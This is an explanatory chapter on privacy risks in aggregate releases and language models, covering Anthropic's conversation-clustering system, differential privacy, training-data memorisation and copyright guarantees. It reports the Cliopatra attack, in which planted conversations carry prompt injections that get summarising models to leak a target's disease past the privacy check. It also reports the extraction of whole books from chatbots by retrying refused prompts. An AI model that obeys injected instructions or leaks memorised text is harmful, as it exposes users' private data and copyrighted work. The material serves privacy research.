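A minimum group size applies to each question separately. With *query auditing*, the system checks before answering whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's secret. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, pointed out that ordinary access controls keep no history of the information they have already given out. A system that audits queries would answer the question about all 12 employees' salaries and then refuse the one that leaves out Dodd.

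However, a refusal can disclose information. Suppose three employees' bonuses total $15,000, and someone who knows this asks for the largest. If the largest is $5,000, all three must be $5,000, so the auditor refuses. If it is more than $5,000, the answer doesn't reveal which employee got what, so the auditor gives it. Anyone who understands the rule can infer from a refusal that each bonus is $5,000.

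The solution is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a *simulatable* auditor, which considers all the data consistent with the earlier questions and answers. In the bonus example, the three bonuses could always be equal, so the auditor refuses to give the largest whatever the true figures are. The asker could have predicted the refusal, and so learns nothing from it. But this auditor also has to refuse many questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

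Simple suppression leaks information in a similar way, because it reveals that few people match. In their attack, Gadotti and colleagues first ask how many people share all the attributes they plan to use to infer Bob's secret. They treat a suppressed answer as a sign that those attributes single him out.

Auditing has practical problems too. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes existing methods as slow and memory-intensive, excessively so when users can ask for arbitrary statistics. An auditor also has no record of what users have learned elsewhere. If it releases the total salary of two people, each can subtract their own to find the other's. And since users can pool their answers, the auditor has to treat everyone as a single user, so answering one researcher's questions may permanently block another's.

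A limit on the number of questions is much simpler. If it is far below n and covers all users together, it prevents the efficient reconstruction attack. It does little to protect an individual target, though. Two questions were enough to learn Ingrid's diagnosis, and a shorter version of the attack on Diffix used at most 32 per person. That version made a guess for only 55% of the people in the dataset, but 92% of those guesses were correct. Gadotti and colleagues also suggest monitoring for suspicious patterns, suspending accounts, and charging for each query, but acknowledge that an attacker could vary the questions and spread them over a long period.

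A limit on the number of questions treats an exact salary total and a very noisy count as equally risky. A privacy budget instead counts each answer according to its epsilon, so answering more questions under the same budget requires adding more noise to each answer.

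## Anthropic Insights: minimum group sizes for AI conversation data

Some published statistics on how people use chatbots also rely on minimum group sizes. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a system called Anthropic Insights (Clio until August 2026) to study its users' conversations. Researchers choose the questions, as they would with the query database, but the results come out as a fixed table of groups that Anthropic can publish, like the hospitals' tables.

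### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system works:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user is asking for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. An algorithm groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
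4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude grades each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that reveal too much.

If a question has a fixed set of possible answers, the system just counts the answers. Anthropic's blog post about the system, *Clio* (2024), includes clusters for dream interpretation, soccer match analysis and crossword puzzle hints.

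The result resembles a k-anonymous table, because several accounts share each description. But a reader can't tell whether a description contains a detail from only one conversation. Tamkin and colleagues say formal guarantees are hard to apply to such rich text, so they rely on several imperfect safeguards and measure how well they work together. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of Claude's summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions.

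A minimum group size doesn't stop a summary from quoting somebody. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other recognisable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings revealed at least one. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and deleted text that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string. Together, these defences eliminated the leaks but reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Mehta didn't test them separately, and the deletion rules were written with the planted strings in mind. Those rules would miss a private fact that the summary had paraphrased.

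### The pilot with outside researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced the results of a pilot in which three outside teams designed their own studies. A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

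The researchers never saw the conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then Anthropic ran the system on its own data. Its staff read every cluster description before sharing the results, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. Anthropic also published the results the teams received.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses another 250,000 conversations, from a single week, to report how people ask Claude about politics. As Anthropic publishes more of these studies, the same person is more likely to appear in several of them.

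### Comparing one study with another

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) discounts the privacy risk of someone comparing studies, because each study has its own random sample and time window. Anthropic says it would revisit this assessment if it ran several studies on one sample or supported longitudinal research, which follows people over time.

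How much protection separate samples give depends on whether the aim is to protect a conversation or a person. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic draws each sample of 250,000 from 100 million conversations, a rate of 0.25%. The chance that two samples both include a particular conversation is 0.0025², or about 6 in a million. That chance is zero if the samples' time windows don't overlap.

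For a person, the chance is much higher. Someone with 50 conversations in each window has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^50 ≈ 11.8%

of being in any one sample, and about 1.4% of being in both. That is more than 2,000 times the figure for a single conversation, and using separate time windows doesn't reduce it if the person keeps using Claude. For someone with 500 conversations in each window, the chance of being in both is about 51%. After ten such studies, even the person with 50 conversations per window has about a one in three chance of being in at least two.

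However, an intersection attack requires more than a person appearing in two samples. Alice's employer knew she was in both hospitals' tables and could find her group from her age and postcode. Someone looking for a Claude user doesn't know whether that person is in either sample, and the clusters have no columns for age or postcode. The secret must also appear in both studies, which is unlikely when one is about how people divide up work and the other is about how they feel.

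No published attack appears to have linked releases from Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's conclusion therefore looks reasonable for the pilot, though only partly because the samples were separate. The case for it would be weaker for a series of studies that asked everyone the same detailed question. The conclusion is also unproven, because nobody has shown that the clusters and their descriptions meet the conditions under which sampling gives k-anonymised tables a formal guarantee.

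A longitudinal study that reported how the same users' conversations changed from month to month would remove much of the protection. Readers would know that the people in one month's groups were also in the next month's, as with the hospital that publishes Bob's diagnosis every quarter.

### Working out a suppressed number

Within one study, different results often describe the same conversations, so separate samples don't help. Anthropic describes a cluster of 100 conversations in which Claude rated the user's frustration as low in 70% and medium in 29%. The system suppresses the number for high frustration because it is too small, but anyone can subtract the other two from 100 and find that it is one.

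This is differencing again, with the total known in advance. Rounding makes the result less precise in larger clusters. If the same percentages described 1,000 conversations and were rounded to whole numbers, the suppressed number could be anything from 0 to 20. A publisher can also suppress a second category, such as medium frustration, so that a reader would know only that 30 conversations were medium or high.

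Anthropic doesn't treat recovering a suppressed number as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. That is reasonable in this example, because learning that one of 100 unknown users was very frustrated identifies nobody. But it means the minimum group size protects less than it seems to. The subtraction would be more dangerous if the attacker could account for the other 99 conversations, which is easiest if the attacker wrote them.

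### Filling a group with fake conversations

Fake conversations and accounts count toward the minimum group size. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this.

Suppose the system drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and an attacker wants to know which disease a target has mentioned to Claude. The attacker knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, and plants 49 conversations about a patient with the same details. If these form a cluster by themselves, the system drops it. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes a description. The attacker wrote the other 49 conversations, so the minimum cluster size doesn't protect the target.

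The attacker also has to get the disease into the description, even though the models have instructions to omit private details. The planted conversations therefore contain instructions to the models that summarise them, a technique called *prompt injection*.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of Anthropic's system. They mixed 1,000 real conversations from WildChat with synthetic medical conversations and attacked 100 targets one at a time, always with the target's conversation in the sample. A small Claude model, Haiku 3, summarised the conversations, and a larger one, Sonnet 4.5, described the clusters.

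For comparison, they asked Claude to guess each target's disease from the age, sex and symptom alone, and it was right for 22% of targets. A simple text search of the cluster descriptions raised the success rate to 34%, and having Claude interpret the descriptions raised it to 39%.

These percentages include guesses about people whose disease the clusters didn't reveal. When the attacker used the text search and made no guesses, it named a disease for only 17 of the 100 targets, but all 17 answers were correct. Claude's guesses would have been right for about 4 of them. So only about half of the 34% came from the clusters, and the attacker could be confident in those answers.

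The attack worked less well on Claude models than on the others tested. On Alibaba's Qwen models, it produced answers for 65 targets, and 64 were correct.

The attack works less often in larger datasets, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the target's cluster. In another test with Claude models, the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. The attack extracted the disease of 26% of targets when the dataset had 1,000 conversations, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. Even at the largest size, every disease it extracted was correct.

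Across four families of models, attacks that used five known symptoms produced 163 cluster descriptions that revealed a target's disease. The automated privacy check flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and sex are common information. This is a weakness of checking each description on its own. An age, a sex and a disease may identify nobody to most readers, but they are enough to identify the target to a reader who already knows the target's age, sex and symptoms.

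Anthropic's human reviewers might notice such a description, so Annamalai and colleagues tested a version that disguises the disease as the topic of an innocent-looking request. With Claude models, this version worked for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised one.

They also extracted secret software keys from 56 of 100 conversations about programming. That test is less convincing because the synthetic users had asked for their keys to appear unchanged.

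In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines (2026) calls the attack a clever new take on an old one, since researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to attackers who add their own records. Unlike an intersection attack, this attack needs only one release.

### Could the attack work in practice?

Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes a study's time window only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and get past automated and human review. A malicious researcher would also have few opportunities, because Anthropic reviews each study's design and runs the system itself.

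Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy lab at Imperial College London. It gave the auditors its description of the threats, the clusters from the pilot and $1,000 in Claude credits. In two weeks they identified no users and found no violation of Anthropic's privacy standard, which draws on draft European guidelines on anonymisation. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description echoed the project's wording. Anthropic didn't consider this a violation, but plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

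The audit is useful evidence about what someone can learn by reading the published clusters, but it couldn't test the effect of planting conversations because the auditors received the clusters after Anthropic had collected the conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues similarly object that the pilot gives outside researchers and their acquaintances both a motive and inside knowledge of the studies, and that neither the audit nor Anthropic's analysis considers this combination. In their view, the system's privacy depends mainly on the difficulty of planting huge numbers of conversations, something attackers already do for other purposes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that collect Claude's answers on an industrial scale to copy its abilities. The company says new defences have cut the data these networks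 collect by around 90% to 99%.

Sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, and the test left it out by always including the target. At the illustrative rate of 0.25%, an attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations for an average of 49 to reach the sample, and several thousand more to be reasonably sure of getting that many. The conversations would also have to come from enough different accounts. That is a lot of work, but an industrial operation could easily manage it. A minimum of 500 conversations would raise the number an attacker has to plant to about 200,000.

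However, planting conversations doesn't make the sample more likely to include the target's conversation, which has a 1 in 400 chance. If the attack then succeeded 2% of the time, as it did with 100,000 conversations, the overall chance would be about 1 in 20,000. An attacker who wants to learn about one person would probably give up. The risk is greater for someone who discusses the same illness in 50 conversations, since the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is about 12%. It is also greater if the attacker has many possible targets and doesn't mind which one the attack exposes, although Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested attacks on many people at once.

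Anthropic is therefore probably right that the attack is a poor way to target a particular person in its current studies. But most of the protection comes from how Anthropic runs the studies, particularly the sampling, rather than from the minimum group size. Desfontaines made a similar distinction before the pilot's data came out. He conceded that differential privacy might be unnecessary because of the sampling and because Anthropic probably wasn't sharing the data publicly, but objected that the original privacy analysis relied on neither.

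### Urania and the cost of a formal guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a system from Google Research that does a similar job with differential privacy. The model that writes its cluster descriptions never sees the conversations:

1. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the clusters, and the system assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
2. The system adds random noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.
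3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list.
4. The system adds noise to the number of times each keyword appears and keeps the most common ones.
5. A model writes a description from those keywords alone.

The last step is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss. The system's total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for choosing the centres, counting the conversations and counting the keywords. If the keyword list also comes from private conversations, building it adds to the total.

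This guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote every conversation except the target's. Prompt injection might change which keywords the model picks for a conversation, but it can't make the model pick more than five or use words that aren't on the list.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. They compared its results with those of a simplified version of Clio and measured the share of topics that Urania also captured. The totals below include an epsilon of 1 for counting conversations and another 1 for building the keyword list:

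| Total ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Topics captured | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 million times | 72% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% | About 3,300 |
| 8 | 3,000 times | 27% | Not reported |
| 5 | 150 times | 8% | About 300 |

With no noise, Urania captured 91% of the topics. The settings that keep most of the topics therefore give a guarantee too loose to mean much, and even the strictest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee while losing almost all the topics. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to their clustering algorithm, which finds fewer useful centres as the noise increases, so a better algorithm might lose fewer topics.

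A model that compared the summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored each system's summaries separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference mostly shows that one set of poor summaries was slightly better than the other. The ratings also measured how well a summary fitted a given conversation, not how many topics were missing.

Noise can weaken real attacks even when the formal bound is very loose. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania whose keywords were the list of possible diseases. With Claude models, 48% of the diseases the attack extracted were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the description. But with Qwen models at ε = 50, the attacker was still right every time. Peter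 Kairouz, one of the three researchers behind the attack, also helped develop Urania.

Combining Urania with Anthropic's sampling would give a stronger guarantee than Urania alone. If a study includes each conversation independently with probability q and keeps the sample secret, a standard result reduces ε to

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

With q = 0.25%, an ε of 5 falls to about 0.31, so ten studies with fresh samples would have a total ε of about 3.1. An ε of 17 falls only to 11. Sampling therefore helps much more when the guarantee is already fairly strict, and at that level of strictness Urania currently loses most of the topics.

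These figures are for one conversation. For a person with 50 conversations, the 0.31 becomes about 16 in a single study. Work on better methods continues, and *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as one of five differentially private baselines. Liu and colleagues leave open how to protect all of a user's conversations together and how to keep the guarantee as new conversations arrive.

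## Memorised training text and sampling many times

Language models can reveal parts of their training text. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. It has *memorised* a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. *Extraction* means getting the model to output the passage. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

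The usual test for memorisation takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The model answers once, using *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token. Developers often publish the share of passages this test extracts. But that figure covers only a single answer with no randomness, while many services choose tokens at random and let people ask again.

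### Why one greedy answer misses memorised text

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, doesn't always produce the most probable passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of a training passage right. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the text was wrong. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, or about one try in six.

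Their paper introduces a measure that allows for repeated tries. A passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if, given its opening, n independent samples have a probability of at least p of including the exact continuation at least once. Let q be the chance that a single sample is exact. By the retry formula, the requirement is 1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, or (1 − q)^n ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

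n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

For q = 0.1% and p = 90%, the right-hand side is about 2,301.4, so an attacker needs 2,302 samples, which can be collected in an afternoon. If q is one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 2.3 trillion samples, which would take 73 years at a thousand per second. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition and formula to models that can fill in a passage's tokens in a different order.

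### Calculating q without sampling

A researcher can calculate q without drawing thousands of samples, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it gives the 50 correct tokens. If each probability is 90%, q is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For q to reach 0.1%, the correct tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 87%, which is very high for ordinary prose.

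The calculation must use the same sampling rule as the service. If the model samples only from its top 40 tokens and one correct token ranks 41st, q is zero and no number of samples will produce the passage. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched.

This method suits developers and researchers, who have both the passage and the model's probabilities. Someone trying to discover an unknown passage through a chatbot has to sample outputs instead.

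### How much repetition adds

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. With enough samples, the rates levelled off at 9.04% and 16.07%. Other training data could give quite different rates.

The greedy figure can also overstate the risk of extraction. With fewer than ten samples and a strict requirement for p, the extraction rate was close to zero, because many passages that greedy decoding reproduces are not very likely to appear in any one random sample.

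Enough samples might produce a passage by luck, so Hayes and colleagues also tested emails that weren't in the training data. At p = 90% and 500,000 samples, the smaller model could produce 0.3% of those emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Most of the extra extraction therefore came from memorisation.

Exact matching still misses copies with a changed comma or spelling. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, developed a search that follows the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original. They tested OLMo 2 32B, another open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Greedy decoding extracted 0.61% of the passages exactly. The share with q of at least 0.1% was 1.42%, which rose to 2.57% when near-copies were counted. The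 2.57% is a lower bound because the search can miss near-copies.

### Extracting whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated q throughout 200 books for 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and counted a continuation as extracted if its q was at least 0.1%.

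Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the extracted continuations covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book, and those with q of at least 50% covered 43%. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the wider collection of books, so a model with a low average can still have memorised one book almost completely.

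Changing the prompt can also change q. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

Cooper and colleagues then regenerated nearly all of the Harry Potter book from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, which keeps several probable continuations at each step and gives the same result every time, so their result did not depend on chance. They fed the model its own output as the next prompt and otherwise only inserted a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter.

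Production chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't see their probabilities and the developers add safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. If it refused, they tried slight variations of the request, up to 10,000 of them. Once a model complied, they kept asking for more. The table shows one run per model on the first Harry Potter book:

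| Model | Variations needed | Requests to continue | Share of book extracted | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | 70.3% | $8.16 |

The shares include only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so resemblances in plot or style don't count. As a control, the team tried a novel published after all four models were trained, and none of them could continue it.

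The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Most runs on the eleven copyrighted books extracted no more than 10% of the text. All four models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to their successors.

These attacks use repetition in two ways. The attacker retries with variations of a prompt until the model complies, and combines different answers by asking the model to continue. Each of those answers already discloses its own part of the book, so combining them isn't an intersection attack like the one on Alice.

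### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A model may be able to produce almost any text with some tiny probability, so a very small q may not by itself show memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. With 10-token continuations, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and the comparable rate for newer articles was about 1.84%. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore reflect predictable text rather than memorisation. With 50-token continuations the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorisation.

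For books, they compared each title with a newer one by the same author. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the newer books had a probability above 10⁻²¹ in Llama 3.1 70B. If passages above that threshold count as memorised, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 samples. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples to reach the same chance, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

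Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage *extractably memorised* only if it passes the comparison and is likely to appear within a realistic number of queries. The second condition matters for privacy, because evidence that a model has memorised a passage doesn't show that an attacker can extract it. For copyright, the memorised copy inside the model may matter even if nobody extracts it.

### Testing unlearned models many times

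*Unlearning* alters a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen information, without training a new one. Researchers usually check the result with greedy decoding. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead score the most revealing of k randomly sampled answers. If each answer is scored only as revealing the fact or not, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers reveals it, averaged over all questions.

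They drew 200 answers to each question. If c of the 200 reveal the fact, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If just two of the 200 answers reveal the fact, leak@1 is 1% and leak@128 is 87%.

One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and a small Llama model. NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is their own:

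| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. A model that had never seen the facts (last row) still answered 62.2% of the questions correctly within 128 tries, presumably because many of the answers are easy to guess. NPO exceeded that model by about 12 percentage points over 128 tries and by 4 points on a single answer. Repetition exposes more of what NPO left behind, but much of NPO's 74.5% may come from guessing.

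RULE repeatedly samples the model during unlearning, collects the answers that leak, and trains the model not to give them. It works very well on TOFU, but on a test using news articles, its leakage score (overlap with the correct answer) rose from 0.15 for one answer to 0.50 for 16 answers. RULE's result on TOFU is also far below that of the retrained model, which suggests that RULE makes the model avoid correct answers more than a model that never learned them would. An attacker might learn something from the absence of an obvious answer.

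### Recognising the right answer

All these tests depend on a researcher who already knows the correct text. Some attackers can also check their results, because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, people can verify phone and credit card numbers by other means. An attacker who can do this needs only one success among 2,302 samples.

An attacker who can't check the 2,302 candidates may not know which is real. Hayes and colleagues compare the samples to an *anonymity set*, a group in which the true text can be hard to pick out. This resembles a k-anonymous group, except that each new query can make the set larger. If the attacker draws 1,000 different texts and has no reason to prefer any of them, a random choice has at most a 0.1% chance of being right.

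Agreement across samples can help identify the true answer, as with the home town that a model named more often than any other. This can work even for rare text. If the true text has a probability of 0.1% and every wrong text has a probability below one in a million, the true text will appear about ten times in 10,000 samples, while a wrong one will hardly ever appear more than twice.

Choosing the most frequent output fails when the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that an older Llama model gave the exact text a probability of 14.31% and a slightly altered version 14.77%. After about 37,000 samples, the altered version has a 95% chance of having appeared more often. More sampling would only make the attacker more confident in the wrong text. Such a small error hardly matters in a page of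 a novel, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

Comparing models can fail for the same reason. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the name of an invented author, Moshe Ben-David. When they sampled with little randomness, the most revealing of 128 answers from the NPO model gave the name "Amos Golan", and so did the most revealing answer from the model that was never trained on the facts. An attacker who looked for names that both models gave, as Alice's employer looked for a shared diagnosis, could easily choose the wrong one.

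Agreement across samples is therefore good evidence of memorisation only when the answer would be hard to guess. A long random password that keeps recurring is much stronger evidence than a recurring common surname, though the attacker may still not know whose password it is.

Some harms don't require anyone to recognise the text. Cooper and colleagues consider a million users who each enter the opening of a memorised passage once. If q is 0.1%, the model will reproduce the passage for about 1,000 of them, whether or not they notice.

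### Deduplication, filters and rate limits

Removing repeated text from the training data should make memorisation less likely. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they appeared in the data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the outputs of three open models with their full training data. In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, when given no prompt or just one common word as when given the start of a training document. Most of this text was duplicated licences, code and templates. The models reproduced much less when prompted with ordinary sentences.

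These findings support deduplication, but neither study trained a model on deduplicated data to measure the effect. Finding every copy is also difficult, because famous passages appear in reviews, essays and quotation lists. Cooper and colleagues extracted well-known quotations from Phi 4, whose developer hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books. Deduplication also doesn't guarantee that a model won't memorise text that appears only once in its training data.

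An output filter that blocks only exact matches to a list of protected text misses near-copies. In *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 1,289 passages that Llama 2 70B could never reproduce exactly under their sampling rule but could reproduce with small changes. In one case the model had a 77.7% chance of producing a near-copy, typically with a difference as small as a space after a dash. A looser filter would catch more near-copies but also block more legitimate quotations.

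Filters that check each answer separately may also miss a book that comes out in hundreds of short pieces. Gemini's safeguards sometimes stopped it from reciting text, but Ahmed and colleagues got around them by adjusting their requests and settings. A filter that blocks only genuine training text can also help an attacker who has no other way to check a candidate, because a blocked answer confirms that the candidate was right, just as the auditor's refusal revealed the three bonuses.

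Rate limits work best against text with a small q. A service would have to allow no more than ten tries to keep the chance of extracting a passage with q = 0.1% below 1%. That limit would need to cover all of an attacker's accounts, and it still wouldn't prevent accidental copies across a million users. Rate limits also do little to protect text that the model reproduces readily. Gemini reproduced most of the Harry Potter book in 171 requests. If people can download the model, the developer cannot enforce a limit, and a single run of beam search may find a passage that would take thousands of tries to produce by random sampling.

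A developer choosing a rate limit also needs to know how large q can be, and the results for *Beloved* show how much a longer prompt can raise it. Formal copyright guarantees and training with differential privacy are meant to limit copying without relying on tests of particular prompts.

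## A copyright guarantee that holds for one prompt at a time

A developer who can't keep every copyrighted work out of the training data might instead try to prove that the model is unlikely to reproduce one. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed the first such mathematical guarantee, *near access-freeness*. In US law, a copyright holder normally has to show that the alleged copier had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Near access-freeness therefore compares the model with a *safe* model trained without access to the work, whose output can resemble the work only by coincidence.

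### The definition

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y, and let safe_C(y | x) be the same probability for a model trained without the work C. The first model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, every copyrighted work and every output,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

Here k is a number of bits, not a group size. Summing the inequality over all outputs similar to C shows that, on any prompt, the model is at most 2^k times as likely to copy C as the safe model is.

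The inequality resembles differential privacy, but it limits the model's answers rather than the model. Vyas and colleagues also tolerate larger values of k than a privacy researcher would, because a few bits of a novel are not a copy of it, while a few bits about somebody's diagnosis can be a serious breach.

The bound is very strong when the safe model's own chance of copying is tiny. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) measured this chance for 758 passages from copyrighted books. A safe model given the preceding text typically had about a 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰ chance of writing the next 50 tokens exactly. With k = 10, the protected model's chance is at most 1,024 times that, so a billion attempts would almost certainly all fail.

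Retrying is therefore not the main weakness, as long as the prompt doesn't contain the passage. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it, and the guarantee allows this. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor.

### Building a protected model

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build a protected model using any training method. The developer splits the data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all outputs. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time and never reproduces the other model's, and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model then reproduces neither work, because each has a probability of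 zero under one of the two models.

For a given prompt, k is at most −log₂(1 − d), where d measures how much the half-models disagree, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In this example d is one half, so k is at most 1.

A second method, CP-k, samples from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output that is more than 2^k times as likely under that model as under either half-model. Vyas and colleagues tried it on a collection of small images to which they had added many copies of two pictures. With k = 500 it rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. Even a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ leaves an exact copy very unlikely, because they estimate that a safe model would produce a given image exactly with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. That estimate doesn't cover near-copies, which are more likely.

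If the half-models disagree almost completely about a prompt, k becomes enormous and one prompt may be enough to reproduce a copyrighted work. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, imagines a training method that stores each book under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Given the description, one half-model always returns the book. The other, which has never seen the book, has only a tiny chance of producing it. For every output except the book, the smaller of the two probabilities is zero, so rescaling raises the book's probability to 100%.

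### Rebuilding the training data one bit at a time

That failure disappears if the same small k applies to every prompt. But Cohen proves that for any k above zero, some models satisfy the guarantee on every prompt and still let a user rebuild the entire training set. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k.

The construction treats the training data as a string of L bits. For k below 1, it works like this:

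1. The safe model ignores the prompt and answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. It knows nothing about any copyrighted work.
2. The protected model treats the prompt as a position in the string. It gives the bit at that position with probability ½ + β/2 and the opposite bit with probability ½ − β/2, where β = 2^k − 1.
3. The user asks about each position many times and takes the majority answer.

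The more likely answer has a probability of (1 + β)/2, which is exactly 2^k times one half, so the model satisfies the guarantee.

If k = 0.01, the model may give the correct bit 50.35% of the time. Let β be the difference between the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect bit, here about 0.007. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of a wrong majority after n draws is at most e^(−nβ²/2). For 99% confidence in one bit, the user therefore needs at most 2 ln(100)/β² draws, or about 190,000.

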